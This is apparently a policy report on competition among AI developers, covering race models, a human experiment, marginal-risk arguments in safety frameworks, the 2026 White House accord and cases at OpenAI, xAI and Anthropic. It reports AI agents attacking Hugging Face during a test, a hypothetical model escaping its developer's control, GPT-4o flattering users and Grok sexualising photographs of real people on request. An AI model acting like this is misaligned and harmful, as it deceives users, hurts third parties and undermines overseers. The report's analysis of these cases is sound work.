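This inequality compares two outcomes for the pair of firms, but it does not determine which will occur, since neither firm can choose for both. To predict the outcome, Fudenberg and Koh look for equilibria, in which neither firm can gain by changing only its own behaviour. When the hazard is below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), permanent pacing cannot be an equilibrium. A firm that breaks away and races sets the frontier by itself, so it faces the same danger as in a joint race, and having a slower rival only increases its profit. It is therefore sure of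 earning at least *R*, which is more than *P* at this level of hazard.

Once the hazard reaches that level, pacing becomes an equilibrium, because a firm that speeds up can expect its rival to do the same. Racing also remains an equilibrium until the hazard exceeds a higher cutoff, (1 − *g*)*α*. If a firm's rival will race regardless, the firm suffers the loss from the rival's progress whatever it does, so *β* does not affect its choice. Slowing down would still cost it (1 − *g*)*α* in profit growth.

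Suppose that *α* is 0.3 and *β* is 0.2, which keeps the difference at 0.1. The cutoffs are then 5% and 15% a year. At a hazard of 10%, both firms would be better off pacing, but they may race anyway because each expects the other to. The hazard must exceed 15% before the leading firm prefers to slow down even if its rival never will. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples from the middle range, a leader that holds back until its racing rival catches up earns about 1.5% less than if it had raced from the start, which is enough to make it race.

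Firms are more likely to pace themselves when safety progress is faster, the hazard is higher and they are more patient. If capability is already far above the threshold, they keep racing, because waiting for safety to catch up would mean a long period of lost growth and continued danger. The hazard restrains them only because it threatens their own profits. With these figures, they would still race at a 4% yearly chance of a disaster that ended both companies, however many other people it killed.

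### Hidden progress and distrust

A firm can respond to a rival's acceleration only after noticing it, and developers often have stronger models in-house than the ones they sell. Fudenberg and Koh therefore add a fixed delay between developing a capability and deploying it, during which the rival cannot see it. A firm that secretly races for the whole delay builds a lead that its rival can no longer erase by racing in return, so a longer delay increases the gain from cheating.

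Pacing fails at any delay if the hazard is below the lower cutoff, and can survive any delay if the hazard is above the upper cutoff. Between the cutoffs, it survives only if the delay is short enough. For the same invented figures, with a discount rate of 20% a year and a hazard that is the same at every capability level above the threshold, the paper's formula implies that pacing can survive a delay of about four years at a hazard of 10%, but only about eight months at 6%. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the companies, such as the non-profit METR, could shorten the delay by reporting on internal models. Their model assumes that a capability creates no danger before deployment. That assumption fits poorly with the attack on Hugging Face, which the OpenAI agents carried out during a test.

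*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models a race between two firms that can each stop only once and never resume. In the model, the danger comes only from advancing the technology, so it disappears when both firms stop, while their profits continue. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, the race ends by a definite point. At that point, even if its rival stood still, a firm that took one more step would increase its future profits by a percentage no greater than the added risk of losing them. A firm can safely stop there because it knows its rival will see this and want to stop too. The race never ends earlier than a monopolist would stop, and fiercer competition for market share can make it last well beyond that point.

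The guarantee holds only if a firm that stops cannot resume. If it could, the threat of resuming might keep a race going past this point, but it might also lead both firms to stop sooner.

Slow detection weakens the guarantee too. A firm that stops first falls behind until its rival notices, and the danger continues in the meantime. If detection is slow enough, racing until disaster strikes becomes an equilibrium, though not the only one. In the paper's numerical example, slow detection alone is a weak obstacle to stopping, because the average delay would have to exceed 15 units of time, when racing brings disaster after one unit on average.

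Distrust does more damage. If each firm thinks it likely enough that its rival is the kind that will never stop, every equilibrium ends in disaster, even when both firms would have stopped. With more trust, the firms may either stop or race, and with more still, a firm is willing to stop first. In the same example, with an average delay of two units, disaster is certain if each firm sees less than about a 9% chance that its rival is willing to stop. The example assumes an extreme hazard, which makes stopping very attractive, so this low figure is no reason for reassurance about real companies.

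Better monitoring can make things worse. If the firms have agreed to stop on the same day, fast detection gives each a reason to keep going until it has confirmed that the other stopped. In the example, suppose each firm sees an 8% chance that its rival is willing to stop. If news of a stop takes more than about 2.3 units of time to arrive, stopping together is an equilibrium. If the delay is between roughly 0.6 and 2.3 units, it is not, and the firms race until disaster. Below 0.6, the news arrives fast enough to make stopping first worthwhile.

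In both of these papers, more danger encourages restraint, but only if restraint makes the firms safe. Fudenberg and Koh point out that if the technology stayed dangerous after everyone stopped, a uniformly higher hazard would prolong the race, because firms that are likely to lose everything anyway have little left to protect. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) also finds that a greater risk of catastrophe does not deter a race. In its model, leaders gain more than followers, and a higher risk widens the range of conditions in which rational actors deploy early even though society can expect to lose by it. Real AI models probably pose both kinds of danger, from building new models and from those already in use, so developers who see more danger will not necessarily be more careful.

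### A race between people in an experiment

These results all assume that players calculate correctly. To see how people behave, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited participants online and matched them in 172 pairs. Each player ran a company and chose between safe and unsafe development in every round. Safe development moved the company forward one step, and unsafe development moved it one and a half. Unsafe development also earned more points immediately, 2.4 instead of 1 against a safe rival and 2 instead of 0.6 against an unsafe one. The race lasted at least five rounds, and each round after that had a 20% chance of ending it. The leader at the end won 100 points, and players who tied shared the prize.

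At the end of the race, a player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in it. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which that player had been unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

Even when the maximum risk of a setback was 90%, the temptation to be unsafe was strong. In a race of nine rounds, the average length, two players who are always safe earn 59 points each. If one of them is unsafe just once, that player wins the whole prize at a 10% risk of a setback and can expect about 99 points in total. But if both are unsafe throughout, each can expect only about 7.

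The results supported neither of the two main predictions the researchers had registered before collecting the data. They expected players to play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but found no significant difference. (They added the 10% group later.) They also expected a player's general attitude to risk, measured beforehand with a choice between gambles, to predict unsafe choices, but it did not.

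The clearest pattern in a further exploratory analysis was that players copied each other. Among players who were level with their rival and had just chosen safe development, those whose rival had just chosen unsafe development had 1.8 to 1.9 times the odds of choosing it in the next round. Players who chose unsafe development in the first round also tended to choose it later.

The finding in the paper's title, that players took more risk when they were behind, has weaker support. After a round in which both players chose safely, each step of lead reduced the odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter, but this effect was barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. The estimates do not show that a lead made players more careful when they had just made an unsafe choice themselves. Because the researchers found these patterns after their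 predictions had failed, a new experiment would need to test them. Fernández Domingos and Han also caution that the patterns are associations and do not prove that one player's choice caused the other's.

*Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) had language models play the same game and a version for more than two companies. The models followed more extreme policies than the human players, whose behaviour varied more. A developer that asked such a model for advice on a race might therefore get a more one-sided answer than from a group of people.

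The experiment provides little evidence about public safety because an unsafe player could lose only their own winnings, and a rival who had been safe throughout faced no setback. Every player also had exactly one competitor, so the experiment did not test whether players would have been more careful without one. A better test of shared risk would let one player's unsafe choice wipe out both players' earnings, and perhaps a bystander's as well.

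## Voluntary promises and the argument that a rival will release it anyway

The players in that experiment tended to copy an unsafe rival. A developer that does the same can offer a justification: the danger exists already, so joining in adds little to it. In full, the argument runs:

1. A rival has released this capability, or soon will.
2. Our own release would therefore add little risk.
3. Holding back would cost us money and influence.
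4. So we may release.

Marginal risk is the risk that a release adds to what already exists. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI, considers it sensible to measure in general and easier to estimate than total risk. But the result depends on the baseline, which could be a world without AI, the models of 2023, the company's own previous model or a competitor's model. Other industries rarely use a competitor as the baseline. The brief suggests that an aviation company could hardly persuade a regulator to accept weaker safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths.

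### Whether the rival really has the capability

The claim that a rival has released a model supports different conclusions from the claim that it soon will. If a rival already sells the model, that remains true whatever the developer does next. A forecast can be wrong, and it can also come true because people acted on it. Two companies with similar unreleased models could each release because it expects the other to, and each would then seem to have been right. Fudenberg and Koh's model of two racing firms has outcomes of this kind at levels of danger where both firms would do better to hold back.

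Even if a developer is right that a rival will release a similar model, there is still time before that happens, and Anthropic's early access programme for Claude Mythos Preview was meant to let defenders use that time. Suppose, with invented figures, that a general release would cause $1 billion of harm a month until the rival's model arrived and none after that. Releasing nine months before the rival would then cause $9 billion of harm to the public, even though such a model was coming anyway.

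Developers also find it hard to tell what a rival's model can do. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it had not yet determined whether the model had passed the threshold for stronger safeguards, so it applied them as a precaution. A company knows much less about a competitor's model. Williams and colleagues warn that published results may be incomplete or exaggerated, or may come from tests that don't match the company's own. Joint evaluations, which some companies have run, could help. Without them, it is convenient for a company to overestimate its rival, because doing so gives it a reason to relax its own safeguards.

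### How much risk one more model adds

Suppose a misuser can defeat each model's safeguards with probability 0.1, independently of the others. With one model on the market, the misuser succeeds with probability 0.10. With two, both sets of safeguards hold with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, so the misuser succeeds with probability 0.19. With five, that probability rises to 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 0.41. The fifth model still adds almost 7 percentage points, about two-thirds of what the first one added, so its developer can't claim that the four earlier releases made it harmless.

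Suppose the harm requires only one source, and one is already freely available, such as an open-weight model whose users have removed its safeguards. Releasing another model then adds no risk of that harm, because the misuser will succeed with or without it.

If a misuser would already succeed with probability *P*, a new model whose safeguards fail with probability *p* raises that probability by *p*(1 − *P*). The developer's argument that a rival will release the capability anyway is therefore strong when *P* is close to 1. It is weak when every existing model has fairly strong safeguards, so it gives a developer with careful rivals the least justification for releasing.

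The figures for two and five models assume that safeguards fail independently. If any trick that defeated one company's safeguards also defeated all the others, the probability would stay at 0.10 even with five models. Real safeguards are probably between these extremes, because developers use similar methods but implement them differently.

The single-source case has its own hidden conditions. Williams and colleagues list three for misuse:

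- **Awareness.** The misuser has to know that the rival's model can help. People may instead try the best-known model, even if it is less capable, and succeed only if its developer has weakened the safeguards.
- **Easy switching.** The misuser has to be able to move to the rival's model without much trouble. Moving from a chat application to an open-weight model can take computing power and technical skill.
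- **No gain from combining models.** Two models with different strengths may do more harm together than either could alone. Williams and colleagues think this condition is unlikely to hold.

Accidents work differently because they can happen without anyone seeking out a dangerous model. If a chatbot sometimes gives harmful health advice, the harm grows with the number of people who use it. A second such chatbot may add little harm if it only takes users from the first, but it adds a good deal if it attracts people who had used neither. For loss of control, Williams and colleagues describe a model with a 1% chance of escaping its developer's control. A second such model roughly doubles the risk, and the two might also exchange code or make each other's behaviour worse.

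A developer that discounts the harm in this way should discount the benefit too. If a rival's model already does the same job, most of the gain to users is available without the new one. The new model mainly adds lower prices and more choice, and much of its developer's profit may be money that customers would otherwise have paid the rival. In the worked example at the start, the developer can't count the full $3 billion benefit to users while counting only the marginal part of the $8 billion in harm.

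### What safety frameworks allow

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what safeguards it will require if it finds them. Thirteen organisations had published one by October 2025. Williams and colleagues found that at least six of these frameworks referred, explicitly or implicitly, to marginal risk relative to competitors.

Anthropic and OpenAI gave the fullest reasons. Both wrote that their own safeguards could do less to reduce total risk once another developer had passed a danger threshold without similar protection. They asked different things of themselves before lowering a safeguard:

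| | Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, May 2025 | OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| What the rival has done | Passed a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards, and so poses a serious risk to the world | Developed or released a model with "High" or "Critical" capability without comparable safeguards |
| Standard of proof | None stated in the clause | OpenAI must "rigorously confirm" that it has happened |
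| Effect on total risk | Anthropic reasons that its own addition would be small | OpenAI must judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm |
| Lower limit on safeguards | None stated in the clause | More protective than the rival's |
| What the company does in public | Acknowledges the overall risk from AI, including its own models, and urges the US government to regulate | Acknowledges the change and shares information to show that it is still more protective than the rival |

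Anthropic revised its policy again in 2026, so the left-hand column describes only the 2025 wording. OpenAI's test was stricter than Anthropic's 2025 test because it required an event that had already occurred, while Anthropic could act on a forecast. Anthropic had broadened its clause in October 2024. The 2023 version allowed looser restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless actor about to cause a global catastrophe, and only in consultation with governments.

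OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the rival would not achieve much alone. Suppose a rival's safeguards fail half the time and OpenAI's fail a tenth of the time, again independently. A misuser who tries both succeeds 55% of the time. If OpenAI relaxed its safeguards until they failed 40% of the time, it would still be keeping its promise, but the misuser would succeed 70% of the time. The public's protection therefore comes from OpenAI's other condition, that total risk must not meaningfully increase, and OpenAI decides whether it has met that condition. Williams and colleagues doubt that companies can reliably compare their safeguards with a rival's when they seem to lack rigorous ways to measure their own.

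In its February 2025 framework, Google DeepMind said that whether it adopted some protocols would depend on whether others adopted similar ones. The company dropped that line in September 2025, but kept the option of using weaker security for a model if it was no more capable than public models that also had weaker security. Microsoft and Amazon compared their models with tools and information that people could already obtain.

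Meta went further and included the comparison in its definition of danger. A model reached Meta's "critical" threshold only if the threatened event "would not occur without this particular model". Read literally, this means that if two companies released equally dangerous models on the same day, neither model would be critical, because the event could still happen with the other one. Williams and colleagues found it unclear how Meta applies the definition in practice.

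Clauses like these can weaken protection across an industry even when each company applies them honestly. One careless developer can set the standard for everyone if others lower their safeguards to match. Protection can also decline gradually. If each of ten successive decisions increased total risk by 5%, and each company considered 5% small, risk would end up 63% higher than at the start. Williams and colleagues think such a drift might go unnoticed unless a regulator or similar body monitored the total.

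Such a clause still has some merit. Safeguards cost money and irritate legitimate users, and keeping one that any misuser can avoid does not benefit the public. A clause that requires the company to announce the change also gives governments a warning. The main weakness of these clauses is that nobody outside the company has to agree that the safeguard has become useless before the change takes effect.

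### The fear of handing the lead to someone worse

Companies also defend releases by making the larger claim that one-sided restraint gives the lead to less careful rivals. Anthropic's chief executive warned in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that not building AI might simply place it "in the hands of authoritarian powers". His sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), explained how a careful company could also make its rivals safer, because they can copy its published safety methods and they compete with it for staff. When recruits choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He reports that once a few candidates have done so, those companies "almost without fail" become much more interested in the practice. He calls this a "race to the top".

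Every developer can claim, and believe, that it is more careful than whichever rival would replace it, but at most one can be the most careful. If all of them act on this belief, they all race, including any that would have preferred a slower pace. The people judging a company's caution also stand to gain from the answer. Outside tests could help settle which developer is most careful, although the ranking of models on Gray Swan's tracker changed with the type of failure.

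In the earlier example of five models, such claims can all be true and still mislead. Each developer could correctly say that without its own model a misuser would succeed 34% of the time instead of 41%, which sounds like a modest difference. If none of the five were available, the probability would be zero. The gap between the effects of individual and collective withdrawal is widest in the single-source case, where no developer can reduce the danger by withdrawing alone but all of them together can remove it.

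Amodei's own account also suggests that falling behind reduces a developer's influence less than the argument assumes. He writes that a company can start a race to the top without being first, though less powerfully, and that being ahead "also accelerates the field". Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic is encouraging two races, one towards safer practices and one towards superintelligence, and thinks this is a poor bargain if even the best current practices are inadequate. He also doubts how much rivals should infer from the recruits' praise for a practice, since they may want to fit in at Anthropic.

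The financial cost is easier to believe. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic had postponed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure its weights and improve its alignment. Amodei called this "very substantial" because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic chose to bear the cost without a security incident forcing it to, so competition evidently leaves a leading developer some room for caution. It is harder to say how much, since the company had not yet shown how a longer delay would affect its sales.

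In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) rejects the argument from cost altogether. He argues that a company on track to destroy the world should take any chance to delay or prevent that, whatever its rivals do, and he supports a position known as "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness". The disagreement is partly factual, because it depends on whether a company that stopped would change anyone else's behaviour and on how much danger its rivals would create without it. In Gan's model, one developer's restraint achieved a little over a quarter of the risk reduction that a common rule would. Restraint by one developer is therefore not pointless, but it leaves most of the danger in place.

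### Promising to slow down together

If a company would slow down but fears that its rivals would not, a joint promise seems the natural solution. Amodei's September essay proposed one. He considered it urgent because AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face during a test. He feared that a more capable but equally misaligned group of agents could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. He believed that spending an extra year or two on alignment could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

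The plan has three steps, and only the first asks a company to act alone:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Outside evaluators, such as METR, receive the same kind of access as employees. They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models. Anthropic committed to this immediately and called on governments to require it of other frontier developers.
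2. **Coordination among democracies.** Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Rivals endorsed the idea within hours. Berkowitz (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*, reported that Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right" and that OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed on the need "to pace the frontier" and promised access for outside evaluators. Neither of these short public statements committed a company to a particular speed. Musk also had a business connection to Anthropic, which is a major customer for his data centres. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya criticised the essay as a case for stopping open source and concentrating power in Anthropic.

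David Sacks, an AI adviser to President Trump, questioned why AI companies should need the government's permission to slow down, as Bolt (2026) reported in *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff*. He is right that they don't need it. Anthropic's six-week delay required no permission, and in August 2026 OpenAI had announced that it would slow development of its Astra model because of cybersecurity concerns. His question is a fair one for any company that calls for rules while developing AI as fast as it can.

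But companies that are free to slow down on their own aren't necessarily free to agree on a common pace. Competition law restricts agreements between rivals to hold back what they sell, and Amodei acknowledged that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support. He also expected a coordinated slowdown to let developers do safety work without giving up commercial advantage, which a delay by one company can't do.

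The November sequel sets a shorter wait for Anthropic alone than it proposes for the whole industry. After training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic would wait 14 days before using it in research to make future models more capable. For an industry-wide law, Amodei suggested an initial wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could lengthen. Anthropic's own wait is less than a quarter of the shortest one it proposed for everyone. This gap is a rare public indication of how much competition reduces caution, though it may understate what the company would eventually accept, since Amodei described the 14 days as an experiment and a first small step.

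Häggström calculated that if six more generations of models separated the start of runaway self-improvement from the point where Anthropic could no longer stop it, six of the shorter, 14-day waits would add only 84 days. The pledge also restricts research but not sales, so Anthropic could still sell the new model on the first day. It therefore does little to reduce the risk that customers or criminals misuse a released capability.

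### Whether companies can police themselves

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei believes what he writes but doubts that embedded evaluators could restrain the company that hosts them. Amodei had compared them to the supervisors who work inside some banks. Karpf replies that governments require those supervisors and back the requirement with heavy fines, and that an evaluator embedded at Anthropic would have no such backing. Either AI investors would fund a salary that matches the company's, he argues, or the evaluator would earn far less than the people at the next desk and eventually apply for a job at Anthropic. Karpf compares such evaluators to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before the energy company collapsed in a fraud scandal.

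The objection is strongest against evaluators whom a company can dismiss. They may still be useful, because even a weak evaluator can report that a company has broken a specific promise. This matters because in Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can sustain a slower pace only if they notice cheating soon enough. But the evaluator must be able to publish the finding, and the company must not be able to end the arrangement when it dislikes the result.

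Karpf is less persuasive when he says that Amodei wants the industry to regulate itself. Amodei had proposed binding tests in June 2026, and his first essay asked governments to make embedded evaluators compulsory. The sequel outlined a federal law with five parts: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on self-improvement and measures to pace the frontier. Karpf also makes the narrower claim that Amodei favours only rules that help Anthropic against its rivals. This is hard to test, because a rule that requires what a careful company already does will help that company whether or not it protects the public.

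Less than three weeks after the September essay, the government chose a voluntary approach. On 29 September 2026 the White House Accord on Super Intelligence gained the signatures of President Trump and executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. "Super intelligence" here is Trump's preferred term for AI in general, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, explain. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

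1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including risks from cyberattacks and from biological and chemical threats. The company should also ensure that its models don't hack or enter other systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
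4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the people who run the controls and from both sets of auditors, and makes sure that the company deals with the problems.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. The accord allows for later laws or regulations but creates no legal requirement, so it carries no penalty for a company that breaks it. Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that AI firms should police themselves. Sacks announced that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, while Amodei called the accord only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

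The outside audit is the most substantial part, since it could reveal that a company has not put its written controls into practice. But none of the four layers sets a level of danger at which a company must hold a model back. Even if an auditor confirmed that every control worked as intended, the company could still release a model that left the public worse off. Karpf's questions about who pays the evaluators and who can dismiss them also apply to these auditors.

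The accord includes only controls that a company can adopt without falling behind its competitors, so it doesn't test whether a promise to slow down would hold. It also doesn't cover non-signatories, including the Chinese companies that publish the weights of highly capable models. As long as one of them might release a dangerous capability, all six signatories can still say that a rival will release it anyway. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues on behalf of the AI Futures Project that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the US lead over China. The group thinks this would probably require an international agreement, and that the United States should pause its own AI research as soon as possible to show China it is serious about negotiating one.

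## Four decisions by AI companies and what they knew at the time

Economic models can show what a developer has an incentive to do, but not how its managers weigh a particular launch. To learn that, outsiders depend on company admissions, employee leaks and investigators' findings. Such evidence exists for four episodes between April 2025 and July 2026: two at OpenAI, one at Elon Musk's xAI and one at Anthropic.

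### OpenAI's update that flattered users

On Thursday 24 April 2025, OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. The company expected the change to be subtle and did not announce it. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The update made the model noticeably more sycophantic, meaning that it sought users' approval at the expense of good answers. OpenAI acknowledged in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Most of the risk fell on users, especially those who came for personal advice, though an impulsive act can also hurt other people.

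OpenAI trains a model partly by having it write answers, scoring them with several reward signals and making high-scoring answers more likely. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes prefer an agreeable answer to a better one, so the ratings probably favoured flattery. OpenAI's early assessment was that this change and several others, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy.

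Before the launch, the company had three kinds of evidence:

- **Automated tests** generally gave good results, but none of those it used to approve launches measured sycophancy.
- **A trial with a small number of users** suggested that they liked the new version.
- **Expert testers** spent time talking to the model, and some thought it "felt" slightly off. They did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and some were more concerned about its tone and style.

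OpenAI's staff had already discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, and its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance. The company considered withholding the update because of the testers' doubts, but launched it because the users in the trial had responded well. It later described the decision as "the wrong call".

By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving. Late that night the company changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

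OpenAI's account is good evidence that user approval outweighed the testers' doubts, since a company has little reason to invent that. OpenAI does not mention revenue, a deadline or a competitor, so the link to profit is an inference. The inference is reasonable because people who like a chatbot are more likely to keep using it and pay for it, and OpenAI's trials also track how much people use a model. But error explains much of what happened. The company had no launch test for the fault, saw encouraging results and reversed course within days. The reversal also cost OpenAI little because the older version was ready to use, so it is weak evidence of what the company would do if safety were expensive.

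OpenAI's launch process made this error more likely. Its safety tests could block a launch, but they mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. The company used its tests for faults such as deception more to track progress than to stop a release. A model that users liked would therefore be released unless somebody made a strong case against it, and a remark that it seemed "slightly off" was not enough. OpenAI has since promised to treat behavioural faults as a possible reason to block a launch, even when user trials look good. It also promised to test for sycophancy and to announce small updates.

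In this case, buyers' preferences worked against safety. A bank notices when an agent deletes its files, but a user may give a thumbs-up to a chatbot that agrees with a bad idea. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes the updated model as endorsing harmful ideas. A New York Times article about people whose conversations with a chatbot had sent them "spiraling" prompted the brief. That article does not establish how much harm this update did in the few days it was available.

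### xAI's tool for editing photographs of real people

Most of the people harmed by Grok, xAI's chatbot, had not asked it for anything. People can use Grok in its own app or on X, formerly Twitter, which Musk also owns. In December 2025 xAI built Grok's image-editing tools into X, so anyone with an account could alter a photograph with a short written request. Starting late that month, users asked Grok to undress women and children in photographs or put them in sexual poses, and it posted the results publicly.

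The New York Times' *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (2026) counted 4.4 million Grok images in nine days and conservatively estimated that 41% of them, or 1.8 million, sexualised women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British non-profit, examined a random sample of 20,000 of the 4.6 million images from an 11-day period. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports that the center estimated 3 million sexualised images overall, 23,000 of them apparently showing children. The figure for children implies about 100 such images in the sample, so chance alone could make it about a fifth too high or too low.

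#### What the company knew

*Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users*, a Washington Post investigation by Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin, drew on documents and on interviews with more than half a dozen former employees of X and xAI. Two sources said safety teams at X repeatedly warned management that the AI tools could let users make potentially illegal sexual images of children or celebrities. A person who worked with the image generator said they had often seen requests to undress someone since spring 2025, and estimated that Grok complied about 90% of the time. In June 2025 a post on X about such requests drew more than 27 million views.

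X's existing protections were also poorly suited to the new tool, because X usually found child abuse images by comparing them with a database of known ones, and a newly edited photograph wouldn't be in it. xAI's AI safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, compared with dozens on similar teams at rivals such as OpenAI. Product safety and model behaviour were mainly the job of a few senior leaders, and three of them announced in early December that they were leaving.

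Musk said he was not aware of Grok making any naked images of minors. He also said that Grok refuses to produce anything illegal, and that when "adversarial hacking" of prompts leads to something unexpected, the company fixes it immediately. Such hacking may explain some cases, but it explains the main pattern poorly, because plain requests worked for most users.

#### What it stood to gain

xAI badly wanted more users. Siddiqui and colleagues report that Musk promoted a new measure of success, "user active seconds", which tracks how long people spend talking to Grok. The company also released companion characters with instructions to hold users' attention through emotion and sex. One of them, Ani, had instructions to be extremely jealous and to expect the user's undivided adoration. xAI had originally told many staff to skip sexual material when labelling data, so that Grok would not learn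 to produce it, but by the summer of 2025 it had changed that rule.

Grok's app had ranked dozens of places below ChatGPT in Apple's list of free apps, but it entered the top ten in January. Its average daily downloads from 1 to 19 January were 72% higher than in the same part of December. Some of that growth probably came from publicity about the scandal, and Musk was also promoting a new version of the model. Because the app is free to download, these figures don't measure revenue.

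Later reporting suggests that sexual content in general mattered to the business. Herald Business, citing The Information, reports that two former employees said adult content accounted for more than half of Grok's traffic. That figure includes role-play and images of imaginary people, much of which may be legal, so it does not measure demand for altered photographs of real people.

The push for users' time and the relaxed rules on sexual content are well documented, though mostly by anonymous former staff. No record of the decision to add image editing to X is public, so the claim that managers weighed the warnings against growth is an inference. Ideology may have contributed, since Musk marketed Grok as an edgy alternative to what he called "woke" competitors. Disorganisation may have contributed too, because X's safety staff struggled to find out which xAI team to contact. It is harder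 to believe that managers honestly misjudged the risk, given the warnings and the earlier requests that Grok had granted.

Other large AI companies had mostly placed strict limits on editing pictures of real people, so the company could not easily have argued that a rival would release the same thing anyway. Specialised "nudify" apps existed, but David Thiel, a former chief technology officer of the Stanford Internet Observatory, told the Post that putting the tool inside X had spread sexual images with unprecedented speed and scale.

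#### Limits on paying and non-paying users

On 9 January 2026, xAI restricted image generation and editing to paying subscribers (Nolan, 2026). Critics accused it of making money from abuse. A payment requirement offers some protection because it reduces the number of people who can misuse a tool and leaves a billing record of those who do. But it doesn't protect people in photographs from users who pay. One would expect this kind of limit from a company that wanted to reduce the scandal without giving up the product.

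In the middle of the month, X went further, announcing that it had stopped the Grok account from editing images of real people to show them in revealing clothing such as bikinis, even for paying users. Creating any image through that account remained a paid feature. TechSpot noted reports that users could easily get around the new block, and the Post found that people in the United States could still make such images in the separate Grok app. xAI then began recruiting more safety staff, but according to Herald Business, its safety team has shrunk since late 2025, when it had about six members.

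#### Slow investigations

Regulators acted quickly at first. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened an investigation on 12 January, and the European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) announced another on 26 January. French prosecutors, who had been investigating X since 2025, raided its Paris offices on 3 February, according to the Associated Press's *Paris prosecutors raid X offices as part of investigation* (2026).

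Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) was still open in mid-October, nine months after it began, with no provisional finding. By then Ofcom had narrowed the case to X's duties to protect people from illegal content. Ofcom can fine a company £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, and in the most serious cases can ask a court to block a site.

The European case depends on whether X properly assessed the risks of adding Grok. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, found that none of X's three annual risk reports had assessed Grok, and that one had rated the spread of child abuse images a "low risk item". European law already required X to look for such risks, so Vergnolle questions whether the EU's new ban on nudification tools will achieve more than enforcing the existing rules would. The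 case was still unresolved when the ban took effect in early December 2026.

FOX 13 Seattle's *French prosecutors pursue charges against Elon Musk, X over child abuse content* reports that prosecutors also made a more serious accusation in March, when they told US authorities that someone may have orchestrated the controversy to raise the value of X and xAI. This is only a suspicion so far, but if they could prove it, the attention would have been the purpose of the release.

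The scandal did create commercial risks. After buying xAI, SpaceX, another of Musk's companies, had to describe them to investors before selling shares to the public. The Star's *Exclusive-SpaceX warns that inquiries into sexually abusive AI imagery may hurt market* (2026) quotes the filing's warning that such inquiries could lead to lawsuits, liability and the loss of some markets, which had happened before. Even so, downloads grew within weeks, and the main penalties had still not come almost a year later. A company that cares most about the near future will give them little weight.

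### Anthropic's decision to withhold Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic made the opposite choice and did not make its most capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, generally available. Anthropic wrote in its report on the model's safety tests that a large increase in capabilities had led to this decision. The model had already found thousands of previously unknown flaws in important software. If Anthropic had sold it to everyone, much of the risk would have fallen on people who depend on that software and have no dealings with the company. Anthropic's safety framework did not require the decision.

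#### Who got access, and on what terms

The launch partners included Amazon Web Services, Google, Nvidia and the security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks. When Anthropic expanded the programme in June, it chose organisations whose code was so widely used that a successful attack could be catastrophic. It estimated that, for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

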